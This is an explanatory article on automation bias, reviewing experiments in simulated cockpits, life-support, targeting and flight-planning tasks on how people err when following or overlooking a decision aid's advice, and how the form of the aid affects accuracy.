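# Automation bias and decision accuracy: how people decide when an AI recommends, highlights or restricts their options

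## How a decision aid can shape a supervisor's choice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a decision aid's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. A decision aid is a system that informs, recommends or restricts a choice that a person still makes. That person is often a supervisor, who monitors a process or system and makes or approves decisions. Psychologists began measuring automation bias in simulated cockpits in the 1990s, and researchers have since looked for it among doctors, air traffic controllers, military operators and people who work with AI systems.

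Automation bias can arise when a driver uses navigation software. The software's routes are usually good, so after a few months the driver stops checking them against the road signs. One morning the software directs the driver into a street marked as closed, and the driver turns in despite the sign. Acting on an aid's wrong advice is a commission error. On another day the software, which normally warns of roadworks, gives no warning, and the driver passes two warning boards without slowing down. Missing a problem because the aid did not report it is an omission error. In both cases there were signs at the roadside, and a driver without the software would probably have followed them.

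Over those few months the driver developed complacency, which is reduced monitoring of a system that is usually right. It does no harm while the system stays right, so neither the driver nor anyone else has much reason to notice it. Complacency is more likely in jobs that consist mostly of watching. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes the growing number of jobs in which automation had left operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

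### What counts as automation bias

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue that a supervisor who follows wrong advice shows automation bias only if evidence against the advice was within reach. A pilot who obeys a faulty navigation instruction may be biased if the flight instruments visibly disagree with it, but not if nothing contradicts it. Similarly, if an aid is right nine times in ten and a participant in an experiment has no other evidence, following it is sensible even on the occasion when it is wrong. An experimenter who wants to detect the bias must therefore give participants some way to find out that the aid is wrong.

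Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude errors that people make under a workload so unreasonable that nobody could have checked. This exclusion is harder to apply because workload and time pressure also affect how strong automation bias is, so an error made under moderate pressure could be either excluded or counted.

They distinguish a weak form of automation bias, in which the supervisor never consults the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the supervisor knows of the evidence but follows the aid anyway. The weak form is close to complacency. One of the cases they cite looks more like the strong form. In the 2003 Iraq War, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The operators followed the system's threat classification even though they had seen that some of its displays were incorrect. Both forms lead to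 the same final decision, so telling them apart requires a record of what the supervisor looked at.

Researchers disagree about why people do this. One explanation is that people save mental effort by accepting the aid's answer instead of looking for their own. Another is that they overtrust the system, crediting it with more ability than it has. The evidence that Jovchevski and colleagues review does not settle which is right. In 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people who believed computers to be the better decision makers made more commission errors, but the link was weak. The same belief had strongly predicted compliance in their earlier work. They attributed the difference to effort. Participants in the earlier study had all the relevant data easily to hand, but when information is harder to obtain, attention and effort matter more than beliefs about the machine. If they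 are right, making contrary evidence easy to see will help more than telling people that the aid can fail.

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias in Article 14, which covers human oversight (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of 27 July 2026). The second International AI Safety Report lists risks to human autonomy among the systemic risks of general-purpose AI (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

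Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to deliver high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, and can disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law may waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum. These rules do not apply yet. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act apply from 2 December 2027. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the emphasis on providers because it does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. This criticism is reasonable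 if the shortcut account is even partly true, since being aware of the bias does not reduce the effort of checking.

### Forms of help, from information to automatic action

Decision aids differ in how much of the choice they leave open, which is the design feature most relevant to the experiments. An aid may supply only information, as when the driver sees a map with current traffic speeds and works out a route alone. Highlighting marks some options or moments as important but leaves every option open, as when the map colours three roads green. A ranked list orders the possible routes by expected time. A single recommendation names one route, but the driver can still take any other.

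A restricted set is a shortlist made by the aid, and the person can choose only from it. For example, a haulage firm's software might hide every road with a low bridge and reject any route that uses one. If the driver may choose a route outside the shortlist, it is an advisory set. In the last form, action unless vetoed, the car changes its route after ten seconds if the driver does not object.

Inattention has different effects under these forms. A driver who has only a map and does not look at it has no route, and soon notices. With a single recommendation, an inattentive driver tends to accept whatever appears. Under a veto rule, doing nothing counts as accepting, so an unchecked error leads directly to a wrong action. With a restricted set, attention may not help, because a driver who spots a good street that the software has wrongly removed still cannot take it. The restriction also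 keeps the driver off the bad streets it removes, so a forced shortlist can lead to better decisions than a free choice. Researchers have tested this possibility with people who label images.

There is some evidence that the form of the advice matters as well as its quality. Jovchevski and colleagues summarise a 2010 review in which Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias tends to be stronger when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports the analysis. They also found it stronger when users aren't shown how confident the system is in each case.

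Engineers had ranked levels of automation in a similar way long before. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels for dividing work between a person and a computer. A teleoperator is a vehicle with sensors and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. Engineers wanted to use these vehicles at depths that were dangerous for human divers, and expected a computer to handle short stretches of the work while the person planned, watched and occasionally took over. The table uses the wording that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000, which later writers usually reproduce. The 1978 version had no separate level for narrowing the options to a few. The right-hand column approximately matches the levels to the forms of help above.

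| Level | What the computer does | Form of help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance with the decision | Information only, if the display lists no options |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Information only, highlighting, ranked list |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Advisory set, restricted set |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Single recommendation |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Single recommendation with an approval step |
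| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Action unless vetoed |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | None |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | None |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | None |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | None |

From level 7 upwards, the person has no choice left for an aid to shape. Below that, the scale fits poorly in two places. Highlighting and ranking have no level of their own, although a list with the best option on top comes close to a recommendation. A restricted set shares level 3 with an advisory set, below the single recommendation, although it leaves the person less freedom than a recommendation does. This is because the scale grades how much of the work the computer takes over, not how much the person may still choose. A restricted set that doesn't let the person choose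 anything outside it may also be hard to reconcile with Article 14, which requires that the overseer be able to disregard the output.

### When advice raises accuracy

Whether an aid improves decisions depends on how often it is right and on what people do when it is right and when it is wrong. Let r be the aid's reliability, the share of cases in which its output is right. Let a1 be the person's accuracy in those cases, and a0 the person's accuracy in the remaining cases, where the output is wrong. The accuracy A of the person with the aid is then

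A = r·a1 + (1−r)·a0

This follows from arithmetic and does not depend on psychology. Silence counts as an output, so an alarm that fails to sound is a wrong output, and omission errors lower a0 just as commission errors do. If a person always follows the aid, a1 is 100%, a0 is zero, and A equals r. When the aid restricts the options to a shortlist, r becomes coverage, the share of cases in which the shortlist contains the right answer, and a0 is zero because nobody can pick an answer that is not on the list.

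In an invented example, people get 75% of cases right without the aid (the unaided baseline). With the aid, they get 95% right when its advice is right and 40% when it is wrong, and the aid is right in 90% of cases. Their overall accuracy with the aid is then A = 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.895, or 89.5%. Automation bias shows up in the wrong-advice trials, where people do far worse than the baseline. The aid still raises their overall accuracy by 14.5 points because its advice is usually right and improves their decisions when it is.

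The supervisors score 89.5%, while the aid alone scores 90%. In 100 cases the aid makes 10 errors, and the supervisor corrects 4 of them. But the supervisor also overrules or mishandles 5% of the 90 correct outputs, which adds 4.5 errors and brings the total to 10.5.

The same equation gives the break-even points. Advice helps when A exceeds 75%, which requires r to exceed (0.75 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or about 64%. With these numbers, once r exceeds about 89%, the correct outputs the person spoils outnumber the errors they catch, so the person no longer improves on the aid's accuracy.

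| Reliability (aid alone) | Person alone | Person with aid | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 73% | Person alone |
| 80% | 75% | 84% | Person with aid |
| 90% | 75% | 89.5% | Aid alone, narrowly |
| 99% | 75% | 94.5% | Aid alone |

Only the second row shows complementarity, which means that the person with the aid does better than either the person or the aid alone. An experimenter has to measure all three to establish it. Suppose the aid's true reliability is 90%. A study that compares people with and without the aid will show a large improvement, from 75% to 89.5%, but won't show that the aid would have done slightly better by itself. If a study instead compares the aid with the assisted person, it will show that the person slightly lowers accuracy, but not how much worse the same people would do unassisted. Both results would be correct, but a manager who read only one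 of them could draw the wrong conclusion about whether to remove the person or the aid.

The measured effect of the aid also depends on the share of wrong advice in the experiment. An experimenter who makes half the advice wrong, to collect enough errors to study, would measure 67.5% accuracy with the same a1 and a0 and conclude that the aid does harm.

The example holds a1 and a0 fixed while r varies, but in practice they may not stay fixed. People check an aid less as it becomes more reliable, so a0 is likely to fall. An unreliable aid may have the opposite effect. Jovchevski and colleagues point to research on algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a system err discount its advice even though it outperforms them, which would lower a1. A more reliable aid can therefore improve accuracy less than the equation predicts from the old values of a1 and a0.

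The other difficulty is choosing the baseline, because an aid may fail mostly on cases that people also find hard. If the people in the example would have got only 50% of those cases right by themselves, the aid's wrong advice lowered their accuracy there by 10 points, not 35. To measure the damage, an experimenter has to compare a0 with unaided accuracy on the same cases the aid gets wrong.

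## A simulated cockpit: missing what the aid misses and following it when it is wrong

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an early experiment using a simulated flight task. It compared the error rates of people with and without a computer aid, which monitored the system and recommended actions, on events that the aid missed. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the set-up in full. The task, number of participants and error rates match those in the 1999 paper, so both almost certainly describe the same experiment.

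### The task and the planted failures

Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes, half of them with the aid. The screen had four parts. In one, participants used a joystick to keep a symbol for their aircraft lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. A map showed the aircraft passing red and blue markers, and at each marker they had to press the button of the same colour. They also watched four gauges. If one gauge entered its red zone, they had to press its button, and if three did so at once, they had to press a reset button. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds even if the participant didn't react.

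The aid announced events and gave instructions in the fourth part of the screen. The unaided group had only the map and the gauges. Skitka told the aided group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the map and gauges were always right. A participant who noticed a conflict therefore had no good reason to rely on the aid.

Of the 100 events in a session, the aid failed to announce 6 and gave a wrong instruction on another 6. Skitka divided these failures equally among the three types of event and spread them over the eight flights. The table gives the average results per participant.

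| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 correct | 71.9 correct |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 missed (41%) | 0.18 missed (3%) |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 3.92 instructions followed (65%) | No instruction to follow |
| All 100 | 88.7 correct | 83.7 correct |

The difference in missed events is very large, and almost a quarter of the aided participants followed all six wrong instructions. The unaided group's 3% looks better than it should next to the 88 ordinary events, because Skitka counted any button press as noticing an unannounced event, even the wrong button. But she scored both groups the same way, so the comparison between them still holds. The 65% has no unaided figure to compare it with, because unaided participants had no false reports to act on. When the aid wrongly reported a problem, the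 gauges generally called for no action or a different one.

Over all 100 events, participants with the aid got five more right than those without it, because the aid helped on the 88 events where it was right. Skitka and colleagues write in their abstract that participants without automation outperformed those who had it, which is true of the events that the aid missed but not of the full set. In the earlier equation, r, the aid's accuracy, was 88%. Aided participants were right about 94% of the time when the aid was right (a1) and about 47% of the time when it was wrong (a0). They corrected 5.6 of the aid's 12 failures but erred on 5 events where it was right, so they scored less than one point above the aid alone.

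On average, these participants underestimated the aid, thinking it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who said it let them off-load responsibility made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. They answered after the flights, though, so some may have been describing how they had just behaved.

Skitka then tried several remedies on another 144 students. Adding a second crew member made no significant difference to either type of error. Neither did displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction, or telling participants that they must check each one. Explaining automation bias beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of 6 under normal training to 2.59, but it had no effect on omission errors. This gives some support to Article 14's emphasis on awareness of automation bias, although people who had just learned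 about it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

### Professional pilots

Trained pilots have flying experience that students lack, but they too have followed a false alert in a simulator. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft, whose main instruments are computer displays, on simulated flights where they could make both types of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes one such trial by the same research group, on a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The alerting system announced an engine fire that did not exist. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without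 other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

So the pilots had learned the right rule from experience but did not apply it. Mosier's group found that experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but the group found this link only in a later analysis of the data. It may mean that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check.

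Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared pilots with and without a decision aid in an experiment on in-flight icing. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that pilots with the aid made more correct decisions than unaided pilots when its information was accurate, and fewer when it was inaccurate. Most of the harm came from pilots who followed a wrong recommendation even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

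### Why people follow wrong advice

A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine may not have looked at the other indicators, or may have looked at them without taking in what they showed. The pilot may also have read them correctly but decided to trust the computer instead, which psychologists call discounting. The explanation matters for design because a more prominent gauge could help a pilot who never looked at it, but probably not one who read it and dismissed it.

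Skitka tested whether people discount evidence that contradicts a computer by giving them the evidence directly, so that they didn't have to look for it. Seventy students read about an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in engine 1, while its gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. They chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport. Skitka scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, and most students followed whichever source was more reliable. A similar story about a car produced an average of −0.01. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check, not because they discount what they find.

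The stories are good evidence that people don't generally prefer a computer's recommendation when both sources are in front of them. But Skitka made sure every student understood what each source recommended before choosing, so the stories could not test the explanation that people look at information without taking it in.

Manzey and colleagues tested automation bias with 56 engineering students, who supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When an alarm signalled a fault, the operator had to identify it and order the right repair. Fourteen operators worked without an aid. The other 42 had one that displayed a diagnosis, and some versions also listed the necessary actions or carried them out once the operator agreed. The researchers warned these operators that the aid was not perfect and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

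To check a diagnosis, an operator had to click on tank levels, flow readings or history graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. A log of the clicks showed whether the operator had opened all the readings needed to test the diagnosis, usually two to four. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly before it got one wrong. Of the 42 aided operators, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 unaided operators identified the same fault correctly, so it was not an especially hard case.

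Of the 18 operators who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 7 had left out a necessary check and 11 had opened every reading they needed. Operators who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because they had noticed that something did not fit. Those who missed it went through the readings at their usual pace, which suggests that they had not noticed the conflict, rather than that they had noticed and discounted it.

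In a second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as the operator had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven operators had accepted it:

- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen.
- One knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, without being able to give a clear reason.

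Three of the four who misreported the readings said that the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the flow was actually much lower. Jovchevski and colleagues' weak and strong forms of automation bias do not cover these people well, because these people checked the evidence without ever knowing that it contradicted the aid. A click log alone would not have distinguished them from the one operator who knowingly followed the aid.

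Eleven people is a small sample, and recall is an imperfect measure of attention because an operator might notice a low reading, dismiss it and then remember it as normal. The pilots Mosier and colleagues studied similarly tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. But only 4 of the 77 operators who rejected the wrong diagnosis failed to recall the readings they had checked, so forgetting was not common. People do sometimes discount readings they have noticed, but inattention explains far more of the errors in this experiment.

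Alberdi (2009) objects to the term "over-reliance" because it can misrepresent why people using alerting systems miss problems. The term also encourages organisations to respond with training or new procedures, which address only some of the causes.

### The effort of checking

Operators in the first life-support experiment checked less when checking took more work. They completed 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults, 93.1% for those of medium complexity, and 91.1% for the most complex, which also required them to adjust the system and watch what happened. The drop on complex faults was largest among operators whose aid also carried out the repair. Most of them opened the necessary readings but skipped the adjustments.

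These reductions are small, and operators mostly dropped checks they could do without. Over time they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, while their checking of the essential ones stayed above 90%. Manzey and colleagues regard this as a sensible way to save effort. Whether a supervisor who checks less than before has become complacent therefore depends on which checks they dropped.

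The second International AI Safety Report cites a more recent randomised study in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. In the life-support simulation, people needed effort to find out whether the aid was wrong. An annotator may already know that a label is wrong but leave it because fixing it takes work. In that case, better evidence would not help, but making corrections easier might.

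### Few failures and perfect gauges

The main objection to these experiments is that they are artificial. Each of Skitka's participants faced only 12 failures and each of Manzey's only one or two, which is little evidence about any one person. Skitka's instruction that the gauges were always right is unrealistic, because sensors fail in real aircraft and a pilot who trusts the computer over a gauge may be acting reasonably. The students also had little at stake, since they took part for course credit or a fixed payment.

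However, the experiments are partly about rare failures, because people stop checking an aid that is usually right. Adding more failures would change the behaviour under study. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, the aid gave half of the operators a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Of these 44 operators, 2 accepted the wrong diagnosis given at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail before. Operators who saw the early failure and worked the longer sessions gradually regained trust in the aid, but they kept checking more thoroughly than the others.

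The instruction about the gauges ensures that following the aid when the gauges contradicted it was a mistake and not a reasonable bet, which is the condition that Jovchevski and colleagues set for calling an error automation bias. The effect does not depend on that instruction or on Skitka's simulator. The pilots made the same sort of error with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, found the same pattern in an air traffic control task where people looked for conflicts between aircraft. An aid raised accuracy when it was right and led to more errors than manual work when it was wrong.

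This reply supports the direction of the effect better than its size. With the same simulator and similar students, 43% of aided operators accepted the aid's first wrong diagnosis in one experiment, but only 20% did in the next. Manzey and colleagues point out that reliance on an aid normally develops over months and years, while their sessions lasted a few hours. Even in that time, trust rose among operators who had not yet seen the aid fail, and operators in the first experiment stopped making some of the less essential checks. But a longer run of correct diagnoses did not make operators more likely to accept a wrong one. Of the 44 operators who had seen 20 correct diagnoses before the final failure, 5 accepted the wrong one, compared with 6 of the 44 who had seen only 5 correct diagnoses.

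## Simulated command tasks: every option, a few options or one

The aids in the cockpit and life-support experiments gave one answer at a time, which the operator could accept or reject. But a commander matching weapons to targets, or a crew rerouting a flight around a storm, has many options, and the aid's designer must decide how many to show. A person who sees every option still has to compare them, while a person who sees only one avoids that work but may never think of the others.

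### Who draws up the list

Mica Endsley and David Kaber compared ways of sharing a task between a person and a computer in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). In a simulation, thirty people had to clear moving targets from a screen before the targets collided or ran out of time. Endsley and Kaber split the work into four functions: monitoring the display, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. At each level of automation, the person, the computer or both performed each function.

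Unlike Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, Endsley and Kaber's scheme separates generating the options from choosing among them. Three of its levels differ only in who generates the options.

| Level | Generates the options | Selects one | Implements it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| Decision support | Person and computer | Person | Computer |
| Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer |

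Decision support therefore offers an advisory set, and the rigid system a restricted one.

People performed significantly worse when they and the computer both generated options than when either did so alone, even though joint generation let people add options the computer had missed. A likely reason is that they had to read the computer's list and think of alternatives while the targets kept moving. If so, the disadvantage should shrink in a slower task, where people have time for both.

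This is early evidence that letting people choose outside a shortlist can do more harm than good. But the study doesn't cleanly compare a restricted set with an advisory one, because at some of the levels where the computer alone generated the options, it also made the selection. Thirty people is also a small sample for ten levels.

Under normal conditions, people benefited most when the computer implemented the chosen action. But when the automation failed, people who had not been implementing actions themselves recovered less well. When the computer selected the action, people reported less workload and had better situation awareness, meaning that they knew more about what was happening in the task and what was about to happen. Their performance improved only slightly. Their awareness may have improved because not having to choose left them more attention for watching the screen.

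### All, three or one

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman published an experiment in 2007 that varied the number of options on display more directly. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes the task. A map showed enemy units in red, friendly battalions in yellow, artillery in green and a headquarters in blue. The participant had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. A second window showed the aid's output, and a third was for communications.

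The aid worked in one of four ways:

| Condition | What the aid displayed |
|---|---|
| Information | The possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, unranked, with data such as the distances between them |
| Low decision automation | All the possible pairings, in order of priority |
| Medium decision automation | The top three pairings |
| High decision automation | The best pairing only |

The aid's recommendations were right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in another. Participants made the final choice in every case.

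When the aid was right, all four displays made participants' choices more accurate. Showing only the single best pairing helped most, followed by the top three, the full ranked list and the unranked display. Correct recommendations also made decisions significantly faster. This was a large part of the reason for having the aid, because military planners want to shorten the time between detecting a target and engaging it.

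When the aid was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three ranked displays but not with the unranked one. Accuracy fell more when the aid was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60%. In terms of the earlier equation, raising r lowered a0, probably because people checked the more reliable aid less.

The most informative comparison is between the two full lists, ranked and unranked. Both covered the possible pairings, so participants with the ranked list could still see the right answer, yet wrong advice made their decisions much worse. Shortening the list to three options or one therefore cannot be the main cause, because the harm occurred even with a full list. The likely cause is the ranking. Parasuraman and colleagues explain that people with the unranked display still had to assess each pairing themselves, so they had their own judgment to rely on. They also point out that the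 unranked display does not hide the raw data, which leaves some doubt about whether the ranking or the accompanying loss of data caused the harm.

Whether to rank the options then depends on how often the ranking is right. Suppose that replacing the unranked list with a recommendation raises accuracy by g points when the advice is right and lowers it by l points when the advice is wrong. The change improves overall accuracy if

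r·g > (1−r)·l, or equivalently l/g < r/(1−r)

At 80% reliability the right-hand side is 4, so the recommendation does net harm only if the loss on a wrong-advice trial is more than four times the gain on a right-advice trial. At 60% the threshold is one and a half times the gain. A recommendation that adds 10 points when it is right would therefore break even if it took away 40 points when wrong at 80% reliability, or 15 points at 60%. The equation weights every error equally, which is a poor assumption for decisions about weapons. A commander may accept a slower choice or a slightly worse pairing in exchange for fewer attacks on the wrong target.

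Parasuraman and colleagues argue from these results that information can be highly automated, but that automation of risky decisions should stay at a moderate level unless the aid is perfectly reliable. The results support the advice about information better than the advice about decisions. The display of three options was the moderate level in this experiment, and it misled people when it was wrong, as did the ranked list of every option. If "moderate" only means that a person makes the final decision, then all the conditions followed the advice, including those in which accuracy fell sharply.

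### Describing the situation or saying what to do

Other experiments had already compared an aid that describes a situation with one that recommends a response. In 1990, Crocoll and Coury had people identify and engage aircraft in an air-defence task. Parasuraman and colleagues report that an imperfect aid harmed performance more when it recommended an identification than when it gave only information about the target's status.

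Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment made the same comparison in a flight simulator. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 approaches on which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that showed what to do about it. The difference between the displays matters because ice on the wings and ice on the tail call for different responses, some of them opposite. Pilots with a status display had to work out the response themselves, so they had a chance to check whether the diagnosis fitted the way the aircraft was behaving.

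Both displays helped when they were accurate and did harm when they were not. The harm was greater with the command display, and also when the pilots were unfamiliar with the type of icing. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that a status display is safer unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Each group had nine pilots, so the direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size.

Inaccurate status information about icing harmed the pilots' performance, but errors in the unranked display did not significantly harm performance in the targeting task. This may be because an unranked list of pairings does not indicate which is best, whereas knowing where the ice is almost settles what a trained pilot should do next. The wrong diagnoses in the life-support simulation were also information and not commands, and many operators accepted them. An aid that only informs is therefore not necessarily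 safe, but it is safer to the extent that people still have to do some of the reasoning that would expose an error.

Professionals also depend on an aid's accuracy in tasks close to their daily work. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation than manually, but performed significantly worse when the automation was imperfect. The controllers seem to have noticed the imperfection, because they felt more confident of managing without the automation when it was imperfect than when it was reliable.

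### How an early suggestion changes the search

These experiments measured people's final choices but show little about what they considered before choosing. A recommendation could harm decisions at that stage by leading people to stop looking for alternatives. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, recorded how people searched for options. They asked 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to think aloud while rerouting flights around bad weather.

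Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning system, with ten pilots to a version. In the sketching version, the pilot built a route by clicking on one navigation point after another, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. In the on-request version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The automatic version had both tools and also displayed a suggested route as soon as the case began.

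All the pilots worked through the same four cases. The table gives the number out of ten who took the computer's suggested route or, in cases 2 and 4, went the same way round the storm.

| Case | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A reasonable northern route close to a storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2. A northern route with better winds | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3. A poor eastern route between two severe storms | 1 | 3 | 4 |
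| 4. A slightly shorter route on the side towards which the storm was moving | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In the first case, all 30 pilots went north. Most of the ten who sketched their own route stayed further from the storm than the computer's route did, and said that the storm might move. Four of the ten drew routes on both sides of the storm, which none of the other 20 did. Those 20 mostly looked at the computer's route on a map of the whole country, saw that it cleared the storm, and accepted it.

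Layton and colleagues consider overreliance and excessive trust as explanations but call them "rather shallow labels". Their own explanation is based on the pilots' task. To sketch a northern route, a pilot had to choose each leg separately, which meant zooming in on the point where the flight could either turn south or keep going. At that magnification, it was obvious how close the southern turn came to the storm. Pilots given a ready-made route could have zoomed in too, but they had no reason to, so the risk was less noticeable. Alberdi objected to the term "over-reliance" on similar grounds.

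The second case shows how the computer's suggestions could help. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, where headwinds added about eight minutes to the flight and raised fuel use by about 3%. Three of the ten never looked at the winds. There were so many possible routes and so much weather data that even experienced pilots missed the better option, which the computer found.

The computer wrongly treated the forecast as certain. In the third case, with its default limits of no turbulence and no rain, it proposed a route between two storms in Texas, through a gap that might well have closed before the aircraft arrived. Pilots know that summer storms there are volatile, so they had grounds to reject the route. Four of the ten in the automatic group accepted it anyway, compared with one of the ten who sketched. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. Chance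 alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 30% of the time (Fisher exact test, p = 0.30).

Before choosing, nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes in more than one general direction, compared with five of the sketching group and three of the on-request group. So the suggestion did not stop them from looking at alternatives. Several generated a western route, found moderate turbulence at some altitudes in its last third, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then took the computer's route without weighing the uncertainty of the storms on either side of it. One of them said afterwards that the western route was better.

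The pilots kept to the suggestion unless an alternative had no faults, a standard they did not apply to the suggestion itself. If this is typical, prompting people to look at more options will not be enough to protect them. They also need to compare the options on the same criteria. A display that listed the risks of both routes side by side might have helped these pilots more than a reminder to consider alternatives.

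Sketching did not guarantee a good comparison either. The one sketching pilot who chose the poor eastern route decided one leg at a time and never compared the whole eastern route with the whole western one. Another flew so far around the weather that he used 24% more fuel than the sensible western route required. In the fourth case, which had only a few plausible routes, the three groups did not differ significantly.

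### Deciding before a deadline

The pilots could take their time, but many military decisions have a deadline, and the fastest way to meet it is to let the computer produce the plan. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, tested whether people use an aid more when they are short of time. The study came from the laboratory of Mary Cummings, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who has studied decision aids for Tomahawk missile operators.

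Participants had to assign missiles to missions. Some requirements were absolute, such as the right warhead and navigation equipment. Others were matters of degree, such as the chance of hitting the target and the number of days before the ship carrying the missile returned to port. At any point, participants could ask the computer for a plan. The plan always met the absolute requirements but was usually not the best possible, and the researchers told participants this.

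Every participant had five minutes for each of two scenarios. In one, a message reversed the priorities with 90 seconds left to revise the plan, so the least important missions became the most important. Among the 16 participants with usable data, the odds of calling on the computer more often were twice as high in this scenario (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Neither their overall scores nor the order in which they browsed, evaluated and matched missiles changed significantly.

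The result shows greater use of the aid, which is different from automation bias. A plan that meets every requirement but could be better is not wrong advice, and asking for one with 90 seconds left may be sensible. The participant with the best score in the hurried scenario trusted the computer's plan, used it and then reassigned a pair of missiles. Some others refused to use an unfamiliar method that the researchers had described as imperfect. Several said afterwards that they should have used it but had felt too pressed to think of it.

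That last comment suggests that an on-request aid is of limited help in an emergency, because people have to remember it is there. The comment may also reflect too little practice. Participants scored higher in whichever scenario they did second, so they were still learning the task during the experiment, and most were students, not trained strike planners. If the suggestion appeared automatically, people wouldn't have to remember to ask for it, but they would see the computer's plan before forming their own.

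### Gains in routine work, losses at failure

A 2014 meta-analysis in the journal Human Factors combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The experiments included the moving-target, targeting and icing experiments and Manzey and colleagues' life-support simulation. The analysts ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated. They counted a condition as more automated if the computer did more within a stage of the work or also took over a later stage. The stages, in order, were collecting information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out.

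They then ranked the conditions by their results, giving two conditions the same rank if their results did not differ significantly. For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is +1 if the result rose with every increase in automation, −1 if it fell with every increase, and 0 if there was no overall trend. The table gives the averages.

| Result | Experiments | Average tau |
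|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people reported it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but made people less aware of the situation and less able to take over. The analysts compared this to felling trees, where the tallest fall furthest, and researchers now call the pattern the lumberjack effect. They found no degree of automation below which people got the benefits without these losses, which makes it hard to defend any simple rule that a medium level is best.

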